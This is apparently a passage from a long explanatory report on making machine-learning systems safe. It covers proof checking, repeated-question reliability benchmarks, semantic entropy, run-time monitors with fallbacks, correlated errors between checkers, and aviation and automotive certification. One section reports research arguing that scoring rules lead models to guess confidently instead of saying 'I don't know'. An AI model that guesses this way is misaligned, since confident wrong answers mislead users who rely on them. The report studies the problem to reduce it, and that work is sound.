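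Users also have to trust the proof checker, which consists of a small core program and the computer running it. Running separately written checkers lowers the risk that a bug lets an invalid proof through. Lean allows a proof to assume a statement without proving it, so someone has to confirm that the proof adds no such assumptions.

This approach suits a task if people can define a correct output precisely and a program can check whether an output meets that definition. The table gives examples.

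| Output | What a program can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Control software | a proof that the code meets its specification | whether the specification is right |
| Schedule for power plants | supply meets forecast demand and no line exceeds its limit | whether the forecast is right |
| Path for a robot | the path avoids every obstacle on the map | obstacles missing from the map |
| Drug order | the dose is within limits and no listed interaction applies | whether the drug suits the illness |
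| Diagnosis from a scan | only the form of the report | whether the diagnosis is right |

The diagnosis fails for the same reason as a proof about pedestrians, because nobody can define a tumor in terms of pixel values.

A check also can't make the model produce an acceptable output. According to *AGDecode*, formal verification usually needs the complete output and often several rounds of correction. Waiting for another attempt is fine in mathematics, but a robot with a deadline needs a safe fallback in case every attempt fails.

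### Right once or right every time?

For tasks without such a check, safety depends on how often the model is right, and a single average can be misleading. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. The strictest measure is the probability that a model gets all 16 answers right when it tries each of the four variants in a group four times.

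| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries and averaged 86% on the strict measure. If their errors had been independent, the strict average would have been about 60%. It was higher because errors cluster on certain questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on every try, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. Repeating a question can expose errors when the model sometimes gets it right, but not when it always gets it wrong.

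Using a second model as a check may not help much either. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant and rarely on the other three. A correct answer to one wording is also weak evidence that a model will answer the next correctly. When one of the 12 best models failed in a group, it usually failed on only one of the four variants.

These figures probably overstate how often the models fail at simple tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong. A single person was also right only 90.8% of the time on the original question in each group. The models' weaknesses are still relevant to safety, since 73% of their wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects.

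The exam tests single answers, while an agent, a model that carries out a task through many actions, has more chances to fail. If a task requires 100 steps to succeed, each with an independent 99% chance, and the agent can't correct mistakes, it completes the task 37% of the time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 14 models as agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, though their models are older than most of those in the exam.

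### How much does a model's confidence reveal?

A language model's confidence is hard to measure because the model can express the same answer in many ways. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning before computing their entropy. For example, a model might answer a question ten times, each time in different words, naming Paris seven times and Lyon three times. Counting each wording separately gives 3.3 bits of entropy, which suggests that the model is highly uncertain, while grouping by meaning gives 0.88 bits.

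On average, semantic entropy ranked a right answer above a wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy that ignores meaning. But a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of zero.

The probabilities that language models assign to answers can be badly calibrated. In Hu and Su's experiment, with no peer pressure, Mistral-7B gave the right option a probability below 0.1% on 20.7% of the questions. The share was 13.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, 12.3% for Gemma-2-9B and 1.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. For a calibrated model it would be at most 0.3%, because at most three of the four options can have a probability below 0.1%.

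The strongest models sometimes express doubt in words. Kelly and colleagues used a language model to check the wrong answers in their exam for hedging. It found hedging in 39% of the wrong answers from Anthropic's models, 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. The researchers did not check the right answers, so these figures don't show whether models hedge more often when they are wrong.

### Do tests teach models to guess?

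In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that common tests encourage confident errors. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess that is right with probability *p* earns *p* points on average, so guessing is always at least as good as declining. Developers who train and select models for high scores therefore get models that guess.

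Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A guess then earns

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure loses one point on average by answering, so it does better to decline.

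Xing (2025) objects in *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* that people would abandon a chatbot that often declined to answer. That is a plausible commercial reason for guessing, but it is a much weaker reason in a hospital, where a wrong answer can do far more harm than a missing one.

A more serious problem is that the penalty helps only if the model's confidence is lower for answers that are likely to be wrong. If it assigns 99% confidence to a wrong dose, it will give that dose at any threshold below 99%. A hospital therefore also has to measure, on its own labeled cases, how often answers above its chosen threshold are wrong, as in selective prediction.

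## How can a system stay safe when its model is wrong?

Even a well-tested model is sometimes wrong, so engineers also design the rest of the system to keep a wrong output from doing harm. In run-time assurance, a program monitors the ML component during operation and takes control from it before it can cause an accident.

In Simplex, the best-known design, the ML component controls the system in normal operation, a run-time monitor checks it, and a simpler fallback controller takes over when the monitor finds a problem. Engineers verify the monitor and the fallback, which are small enough to analyze, and leave the ML component unverified. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends this design for cars and drones that use large pretrained models. *RTAEval* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) describes a variant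 that filters the ML component's commands instead of switching it off. A filter might cut a requested speed of 20 m/s to 15 m/s.

The monitor has to be more trustworthy than the component it watches. If both use the same code to prepare camera images, that code has to meet the monitor's standard too, according to *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023). Engineers also have to show that no failure of the ML component can make the monitor fail. In *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020), Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues put the monitor for an unmanned aircraft on a separate chip and analyzed its resource use in advance.

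### Switching while the fallback can still recover

The monitor has to act before something goes wrong, by keeping the system in recoverable states, meaning states from which the fallback can still avoid an accident. A car travelling at 20 m/s toward a wall 10 m away has not crashed yet, but no fallback can prevent the crash.

Let *T* be the time from one check until a fallback ordered at the next check would take effect. The monitor lets the ML component continue only if every state the system could reach within *T* is recoverable. If the next check fails, the fallback takes over in a recoverable state. If it passes, the same reasoning applies to the check after that. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays safe whatever the ML component does, and the proof doesn't depend on the component's error rate.

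For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed *v*, with braking deceleration *a*, the distance needed is

*d* = *vT* + *v*²/(2*a*).

Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s². The next check is 0.1 seconds away, processing takes 0.1 seconds, and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, so *T* is 0.4 seconds. The car covers 8 m during the delay and 25 m while braking, for a total of 33 m.

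Small errors in these assumptions have serious effects. If the monitor switches at 33 m but the delay is 0.6 seconds, the car hits the obstacle at 8 m/s. If the delay is right but the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it hits at about 14 m/s. If the ML component accelerates the car at 2 m/s² during the delay, the required distance rises to 35.2 m.

The monitor may have to act before any obstacle appears. If its sensor reaches only 30 m at night, the car can't safely drive faster than about 18.9 m/s, even if it holds its speed during the delay.

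### How much is a checker worth?

A monitor can check a distance with a short calculation, but no similar calculation can determine whether a shape is a pedestrian. For that, engineers often use an uncertainty score or a second model. How useful either check is depends on how many of the first model's errors it catches.

A monitor may catch fewer of a model's errors in use than in a test where engineers inserted errors into ordinary cases, because the cases that are hard for the model may also be hard for the monitor. If the model errs once in 1,000 cases, a monitor that catches 99% of errors in the test but only half in use would leave one uncaught error in 2,000 cases instead of the expected one in 100,000, which is 50 times as many.

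Even a weak correlation can do this. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the probability that two checkers fail together:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates, and ρ is the correlation between the failures. In the example, *p*₁ is 0.1% and *p*₂, the share of cases in which the monitor would miss an error, is 1%. A correlation of only 0.16 raises the joint failure rate from one in 100,000 to one in 2,000.

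### Separate programs, shared mistakes

Separately written versions of a program can fail on the same input far more often than they would if their failures were independent. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Students at two universities wrote the versions separately, and each version had to pass 200 tests. At least two versions failed on 1,255 of the million inputs that followed, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent.

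Some pairs were much worse. Version 20 was right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, yet it failed on all 323 inputs that version 8 got wrong. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3. The two versions came from different universities. Comparing their outputs could have revealed these errors only where they gave different wrong answers.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one version. For example, more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases in which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson caution that their result comes from a single small program and don't conclude that redundancy is useless. Interest in redundancy has revived because language models make extra versions cheap to write, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

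Learned models also share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), language models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a majority vote fails when most of the models choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors, so replacing both a model and its checker with better ones may reduce the benefit of having a checker.

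Choosing models from different developers did little to prevent shared errors in tests by Gorbett and colleagues. They applied simple classifiers to each model's internal signals to detect whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

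Gorbett and colleagues also show how engineers can find some shared errors without labels. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72, they have both accepted the same false claim. Counting such contradictions gives a lower limit on how often this happens, because it misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

Safety calculations that multiply failure rates can understate the risk when failures are not independent. *Functional Uncertainty in Real-Time Safety-Critical Systems* (Baruah, Burns and Griffin, 2022) considers a vehicle that runs several hazard detectors in turn until their combined uncertainty is low enough. If the deadline arrives first, an emergency handler takes over. Two detectors with uncertainties of one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 would have a combined uncertainty of one in 10 million if they were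 independent. If both fail in the same fog, the true figure could be as high as one in 10,000.

A checker that uses different information from the model, such as radar instead of a camera, is less likely to fail in the same cases. Engineers should still measure what fraction of the model's actual errors it catches.

### An aircraft that taxis by camera

An aircraft's position on a taxiway is easier to check than the identity of a pedestrian, because instruments other than a camera can measure it. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration built on Boeing's experimental taxiing software. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centerline, and this estimate guides the steering. The system has to keep the aircraft on the taxiway without stopping it unnecessarily.

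Three monitors estimate the same distance with conventional algorithms:

- The GPS monitor adds up measured velocities and is the preferred source.
- The vision monitor looks for the painted line by its edges. It takes over if GPS is missing or less accurate, and it can also correct the GPS position.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations when neither of the others is available.

The inertial monitor is useful only briefly, because its errors build up. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² shifts the estimated position by 0.5 m after 10 seconds and by 18 m after a minute.

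A selector chooses the monitor with the most confident estimate. A second program, the contingency manager, then orders normal speed, a lower speed or a halt, based on where the aircraft is and where it would come to rest. Suppose the aircraft moves at 10 m/s, points 3 degrees away from the centerline and brakes at 2 m/s². It would travel 25 m and drift 1.3 m sideways before stopping. At 5 m/s, it would travel 6.25 m and drift 0.33 m. Slowing down leaves more room for error and gives the network time to improve its estimate. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data, which helps determine when to resume normal speed.

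The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, along with a proof that both programs match those specifications. It then tested the system with deliberately bad networks. One was trained only on morning images and run at 4 p.m., and another was trained only on afternoon images and run at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

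These tests show that the design can contain the errors of a badly wrong network, but not how often it would miss a rarer fault. Glare could cause errors in both the network and the vision monitor if they use the same camera, and the monitor's error could then carry over into the GPS position.

Cofer asks whether engineers can always build a monitor and fallback that are easier to verify than the network. They can for taxiing, but it is harder for a pedestrian detector, because a simple radar rule that brakes for every object would also brake for harmless ones.

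Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes a later demonstration of collision avoidance in which a neural network and a conventional backup each propose a route. A monitor predicts the paths of both aircraft, assesses the two routes and selects one. Because the monitor checks the consequences of a route, it doesn't require an explanation of how the network produced it.

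Engineers can also derive a monitor's rule from the safety requirement. In *Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Pasareanu (2024) replaces the perception network with a simplified model and works out which outputs would keep the whole system safe. A monitor can then check whether the real network's outputs are among them.

### Three computer systems that reject uncertain predictions

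How an uncertainty score and a fallback work together depends heavily on the time available. *When Machine Learning Isn't Sure* (Gohil, Stojkovic and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three data center tasks. Errors there cause delays and wasted computing rather than injuries, but the design choices are similar to those for a car.

| Task | Time available | Best usable uncertainty estimate | Fallback |
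|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting how much memory bandwidth a new server needs | minutes | spread of a Bayesian neural network's predictions | a detailed simulation, or rejecting the design |
| Dividing processors among parts of an online service | milliseconds | width of a conformal interval | a rule based on processor use |
| Choosing which of two drives should handle a request | microseconds | distance from the average training input | sending the request to both drives |

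In server provisioning, six ordinary models had average errors of 6.6% to 8.5% on server types in their training data, and 56% to 94% on Amber, a type missing from that data. The researchers then trained a Bayesian neural network, which stores a range of possible values for each weight and gives a spread of predictions. Its error was still 47.7% on Amber, compared with 8.7% on the types in its training data, but its uncertainty rose from 1.2 to 15.6 gigabytes per second, which was a clear warning that its predictions for Amber were unreliable.

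The score also distinguished new server types that the network could predict reasonably well from those it could not. Trained on only two server types, the network predicted two others with errors of about 12% and low uncertainty. Designers could use those predictions and run the simulator, which takes hours, only for servers like Amber.

**Cluster management** has to keep a service's response times within a limit. The existing model, Sinan, was trained on loads of up to about 150 users. At 450 users, over 22% of its results violated the limit. The rules of this task did not allow the researchers to replace the model, so they added a conformal interval around its predictions. If the interval was too wide, a simple rule adjusted the processors instead. This cut violations by 2% to 11% with similar processor use. The rule ran at the same time as the model, so its answer was ready when needed.

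A Bayesian network did better, cutting violations by 4% to 16%, but using it would have meant replacing Sinan. A very cautious rule with no model had the fewest violations but used up to three times as much processor capacity. The conformal interval served only as a warning sign here, since its coverage guarantee doesn't hold for loads unlike the calibration data.

**Storage admission** left the least time for checking each request. A normal request takes about 100 microseconds, but a Bayesian network needed 238 microseconds to judge one. Conformal prediction took about 500 microseconds with 1,000 calibration cases. It was faster with 100, but flagged 99.84% of requests. Measuring the distance to the average training input took 7 microseconds.

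Two ways of measuring that distance reduced the 99.9th percentile of delay by similar amounts. Straight-line distance cut it by 56% and flagged 5.22% of requests, while Mahalanobis distance cut it by 57% but flagged 17.25%. Gohil and colleagues prefer straight-line distance because it leads to far fewer duplicate requests.

They recommend running a fallback that needs little computation alongside the model when time is short, and running one that needs a lot only after the model's prediction has failed the check. They acknowledge that their method reduces the harm from wrong predictions but doesn't prevent it. The system still acts on a wrong prediction if the model's uncertainty is low.

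### False alarms and systems that cannot stop

A fallback is usually worse at the system's job than the ML component, or engineers would use it all the time. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, 2020) notes that recovery controllers are safe but likely to disrupt the mission. If a car's monitor checks ten times a second and wrongly flags one safe case in 10,000, the car brakes unnecessarily about every 17 minutes.

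Requiring three flags in a row would prevent many false alarms, but it would add 0.2 seconds to the delay. In the braking example, the extra delay would mean hitting the obstacle at 8 m/s instead of stopping in time. The monitor could compensate by starting to brake from further away, but it would then interrupt more safe journeys.

The fallback also needs a safe state to reach. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if the programs disagreed. A train can wait at a red light, but an aircraft in the air can't stop, and a car that stops in a freeway lane may cause a crash.

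*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a hypothetical aircraft that uses cameras to steer along the runway after touchdown. It has three cameras, each with its own neural network and a filter that rejects unfamiliar images. Darkness affects all three cameras at once, and in tests the network's squared error was four to six times as high at night as in other conditions. If all three filters reject their images, the aircraft loses its steering data, which the paper rates as catastrophic, so rejecting images is safe only if something else can steer.

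Handing control to a person has similar limits. If a driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and act, a car at 30 m/s travels 150 m before the driver responds. An automatic fallback has to keep the car safe for at least that long. In the runway analysis, a failure remains potentially catastrophic even when a pilot can override the system. Ancel (2024) describes NASA drone tests in which emergency maneuvers could start automatically or be started by the pilot, so safety need not depend on the pilot reacting first.

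The fallback can also run out of resources. Suppose a drone normally needs 10% of its battery to fly home but may need 20% in strong wind. At 15% in that wind, it is still flying normally but is no longer in a recoverable state. Similarly, if a change in workload made every request look unfamiliar, the storage fallback would send each one to both drives, which could nearly double the number of requests when the drives were already busy.

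### Which parts rest on proof?

In the Simplex design, engineers can prove that the monitor follows its rule and that the fallback avoids an accident under stated assumptions. They need tests to find out how often those assumptions hold. The table applies this to the braking car.

| Part of the system | What a proof can establish | What measurements have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | it orders braking whenever the measured distance is too short | how often the measured distance is wrong by more than the allowed margin |
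| Switch | the brakes obey the fallback after such an order | how often the hardware fails |
| Fallback | the car stops in time if braking reaches 8 m/s² | how often the road or brakes provide less |
| Timing | the delay stays within 0.4 seconds on the modeled hardware | whether the real hardware matches the model |
| ML component | nothing is needed for safety | how often it triggers the fallback |

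If the proofs are correct and cover every kind of obstacle in the operating domain, an accident requires at least one assumption to fail. Its probability is therefore at most

P(distance wrong) + P(hardware fails) + P(braking too weak) + P(response too late).

This sum is valid even if the failures are correlated, because it adds the probabilities instead of multiplying them. If each of the four probabilities is at most one in a million per hour, the total is at most four in a million per hour. By the rule of three, showing each limit with 95% confidence takes about 3 million hours without that failure. Engineers may already have long records for brakes and radar, but they have none for a newly trained network.

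If the monitor relies on a learned detector to find the obstacle, the sum also has to include the probability that this detector misses it. If the ML component uses the same detector, the guarantee also depends on the ML component's errors.

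## What evidence do regulators and standards accept?

A company that wants to put an ML component in an aircraft or a car has to convince people who did not build it that the result is safe. Proofs, test results and monitors each support part of that conclusion, and the company has to show how they combine to support all of it.

### Claims and the evidence for them

A safety case breaks a broad claim, such as "this car is safe enough for these roads", into smaller claims that evidence can support directly. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, relies on such cases. According to the National Academies, developers have to give evidence for every claim and explain how the evidence supports it.

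The table shows part of a simplified safety case for SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian braking system, based on its published requirements and results.

| Claim | Evidence | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m | It missed 3.2% in held-back test images | The test images resemble the scenes the car will meet |
| Every answer arrives within 100 milliseconds | The longest measured time was 51.6 milliseconds | The car's computer is as fast and as lightly loaded as the test computer |
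| A detected pedestrian is safe | The car avoided 23 of 25 in simulated encounters | Real pedestrians move like the simulated ones |

The last row shows why a reviewer has to check the reasoning as well as the evidence. Two collisions in 25 encounters contradict the claim as written, so the developers would have to narrow it, for example by excluding people who run toward the car from close by.

If a safety case's conclusion depends on five claims and a reviewer is 95% confident in each, confidence in the conclusion may be as low as 75%. A safety case can also look complete while omitting a hazard. If nobody thought of freeway construction zones, the case will contain no claim about them, so no evidence will appear to be missing.

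### What aviation regulators ask for

Aviation authorities require more evidence for functions whose failure could do more harm. They assign each function a development assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety.

For ordinary aircraft software, engineers follow the DO-178C standard. They trace the code to written requirements and measure how much of it their tests have exercised. Neither method reveals much about a neural network. Nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can reach 100% coverage, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree.

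The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore asks for "learning assurance", which is evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs as required. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its guidance asks applicants to:

- choose performance measures and test the model on independent data that reflect operating conditions;
- calculate a bound on how well the model generalizes to new inputs;
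- check that the data are complete, accurate and correctly labeled;
- show that converting the model to run on the aircraft's computer does not make it worse.

The bound on generalization is only as good as the evidence that the data represent the operating domain.

EASA describes this 2024 guidance as a first set of objectives rather than definitive rules, though it can apply the objectives in individual certification projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only models that learn from labeled examples before installation, and none at level A or B. This would exclude the camera-based runway system from the previous section, because losing its steering data could be catastrophic.

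EASA is now turning the guidance into rules. In November 2025 it proposed general standards for AI systems that assist people or work with them. The comment period closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general standards to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and on operations with no person present.

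Companies will also need a detailed standard to follow. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, are jointly preparing one as ARP6983 and ED-324. Their slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe a first issue limited to level C and below, and to models that learn from labeled data and then stay fixed. The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. The committee had planned to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of December 31, 2026.

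The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts from individual applications and plans to write general guidance later. It has told companies to set requirements for six characteristics of each model and to show that the deployed system meets them. The table compares these expectations with EASA's guidance, using Bezzecchi and colleagues and a September conference paper (EASA, 2026).

| Evidence | EASA | FAA |
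|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Targets set by the applicant, and a bound on generalization | A requirement for expected error, set for each system |
| Process | Records of the data, training and later changes | Existing aviation processes, with additions agreed case by case |
| Operating domain | Declared limits, and data that represent the domain | Data covering all valid inputs, and an account of behavior outside the domain |
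| Uncertainty | Information for users about the system's limits and assumptions | A statistical measure of how good the output is |
| Monitoring | Ways to detect declining performance and changes in the data during use | Not among the six characteristics |
| Timing | A new assessment if the computer changes | Not among the six characteristics |

Neither regulator sets a single error rate that every model must meet. Timing is covered only indirectly, because DO-178C already requires engineers to examine worst-case running time and the draft ED-324 leaves that standard unchanged.

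The FAA also asks about sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. A formal proof of robustness around test inputs would be direct evidence of low sensitivity near those inputs. EASA also asks for evidence of resilience to small changes. Bezzecchi and colleagues list formal methods and run-time monitors among the techniques being explored for meeting EASA's objectives.

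### A network that recommends a cruising altitude

Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft electronics, chose a modest function to find out how the FAA would approve a neural network. The function, Recommended Cruise Level, suggests the best altitude to the pilot. A conventional algorithm can do this but needs a lot of computation, so Collins used a small network instead. The function has level D because it only advises the pilot, who makes the decision.

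Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe how the company made its case:

1. It described the network's design, its purpose and the conditions in which it would operate.
2. It documented how it had collected and prepared the data, and how it had trained the network, including the tools and settings.
3. It submitted test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.
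4. It agreed with the FAA on how this evidence could satisfy existing rules. They recorded the agreement in an Issue Paper, a document the FAA uses for questions its rules do not yet answer.

Kyle Ford, a Collins engineer quoted in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), says the company worked directly with the FAA on this for more than a year. He says Collins freezes a network after training and verification, so the same input always gives the same output. The network had to meet the usual assurance requirements even though it was only one part of a larger program.

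The approved Issue Paper specifies what evidence is acceptable. Bezzecchi and colleagues report neither the network's error rate nor the limit it had to meet, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the tests were.

Cruising altitude is also an unusually easy case. The conventional algorithm can calculate the right answer for any input, so engineers can label as many test cases as they like without human judgment. If they drew 3 million independent cases from the operating domain and found no unacceptable answers, they could claim with 95% confidence that at most one answer in a million is unacceptable for inputs drawn the same way. No algorithm can supply the right answers for a pedestrian detector. The approval therefore shows that a regulator will accept a learned function when the stakes are low and an algorithm can calculate the right answers. It is weak evidence that the regulator would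 accept one that has to recognize people.

Updates are another difficulty. Under EASA's guidance, when the computer or development environment changes, the company must analyze which evidence it has to produce again. The FAA's first approvals will cover only models that stay fixed after deployment. Jean-Guillaume Durand of the aircraft company Joby Aviation told Evans that periodic updates could improve safety without full recertification, but that regulators and industry still have to define how.

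### Road vehicles and the EU AI Act

Carmakers can use ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. It covers trained models inside the vehicle and describes safety-related properties that developers can use to build "a convincing safety assurance claim", according to BSI, the British standards body. Like UL 4600, it therefore supports an argument that a reviewer has to assess.

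Evidence from cars already in use is less well organized. Updates, worn sensors and new traffic conditions can all make a car less safe than when it was approved. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes safety assessment during use as still a concept rather than a practice. Regulators learn about some problems from incidents and recalls, as they did with Waymo's cars in freeway construction zones, but only after the cars have behaved dangerously.

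The EU AI Act, which covers many industries, entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its obligations apply in phases. It sorts AI systems by risk and sets stricter requirements for high-risk ones, including those on accuracy and robustness in Article 15. In aviation, these requirements must work alongside existing safety rules. EASA wrote its November 2025 proposal in response to the Act's high-risk requirements, so aircraft makers can expect to meet them through detailed aviation specifications.

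### Does a careful process produce a safe model?

The FAA objects that the draft ED-324 puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the model they deploy. This objection is serious because the same process can produce good and bad models. In Lee's supply-chain study, a few training runs failed badly during the pandemic although they differed from the others only in their random seeds. Records of the process would have looked the same for every run.

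Process evidence is also weaker for networks than for ordinary software. When engineers can trace every line of code to a requirement, they have some reason to think the program does nothing beyond its requirements. Collins Aerospace (2023) notes that this reasoning fails for a network, and asks how developers could show that training has introduced no unintended behavior.

Supporters of the draft can reply that it does include performance. SAE International and EUROCAE describe their approach as performance-based, with thresholds and accepted errors set for the whole system. Excluding levels A and B also limits the harm a bad model could do. Testing the finished model would not have solved the problem in Lee's study, because the runs that later failed had looked much like the others on earlier records.

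Reliable test results also depend on a sound development process. Suppose a model gets 5% of new images wrong, but a fifth of the test images were also in its training data and it gets all of those right. The measured error rate will be 4%, and only records of how the developers handled the data can reveal the mistake. Neophytides (2026), in *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development*, concludes that good technical performance is not enough without traceability, representative data and a predictable fallback, among other things.

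The FAA seems right that a safety claim must ultimately be about the deployed model, since that is what runs on the aircraft. But regulators also need process evidence to support the assumptions behind the tests, because without it they can't interpret the results.

Regulators can avoid much of this dispute for some software tools. EASA says a tool may need no qualification of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. Mathematicians use the same reasoning when they trust a computer-checked proof without trusting the model that wrote it.

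### Do hardware failure targets suit a network?

Safety engineers give hardware numerical failure targets because parts break at random, at measurable rates. Software does not wear out. A program either contains a fault or it doesn't, and any fault is in every copy. The certification company exida describes a consensus in automotive safety that engineers should analyze hardware quantitatively and software qualitatively.

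A trained network is a fixed program, and SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. But a detector whose requirement allows it to miss 7% of pedestrians can be "correct" in this sense and still miss people every day. Treating the model as software therefore does not remove the need to measure its error rate.

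*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a statistical framework for certifying AI, arguing in part that formal verification cannot handle networks with more than a few thousand neurons. That limit is out of date, since a verifier in the 2026 competition proved every statement it was given about an image classifier with 138 million parameters. A better reason to use statistics is that there is no formal definition of a pedestrian. A numerical target also gives developers a test they can clearly fail, whereas reviewers may disagree about whether an argument is convincing.

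The usual calculations for hardware can give badly wrong results for neural networks. Multiplying failure rates makes sense for redundant parts that fail independently, but three copies of the same network will all misclassify the same image.

Hardware targets usually limit failures per hour of operation, while a network's error rate counts errors per input. At ten images a second, a car's network processes 36,000 images an hour, so an error rate of one in a million means an average of one wrong answer every 28 hours. The danger also depends on how the errors are spread over time. If they are scattered, the network may get the next image right before the car reacts to the error. If they come in runs of 20, a run occurs only about once every 560 hours, but each one leaves the car without a correct answer for two seconds.

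A network's error rate also changes with its operating conditions, such as how much of the driving is at night. Hardware failure rates depend on conditions too, such as heat and vibration, but engineers can usually measure those more easily than they can describe everything a camera might see.

A numerical target is therefore easier to justify for a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian, than for a network on its own. Engineers can set a limit per hour or per mile in a stated operating domain and divide it among the ways the system could fail, as in the braking car calculation. The network's share then becomes a limit on dangerous misses per encounter with a pedestrian, and engineers can test the network against that limit separately for day, night and rain.
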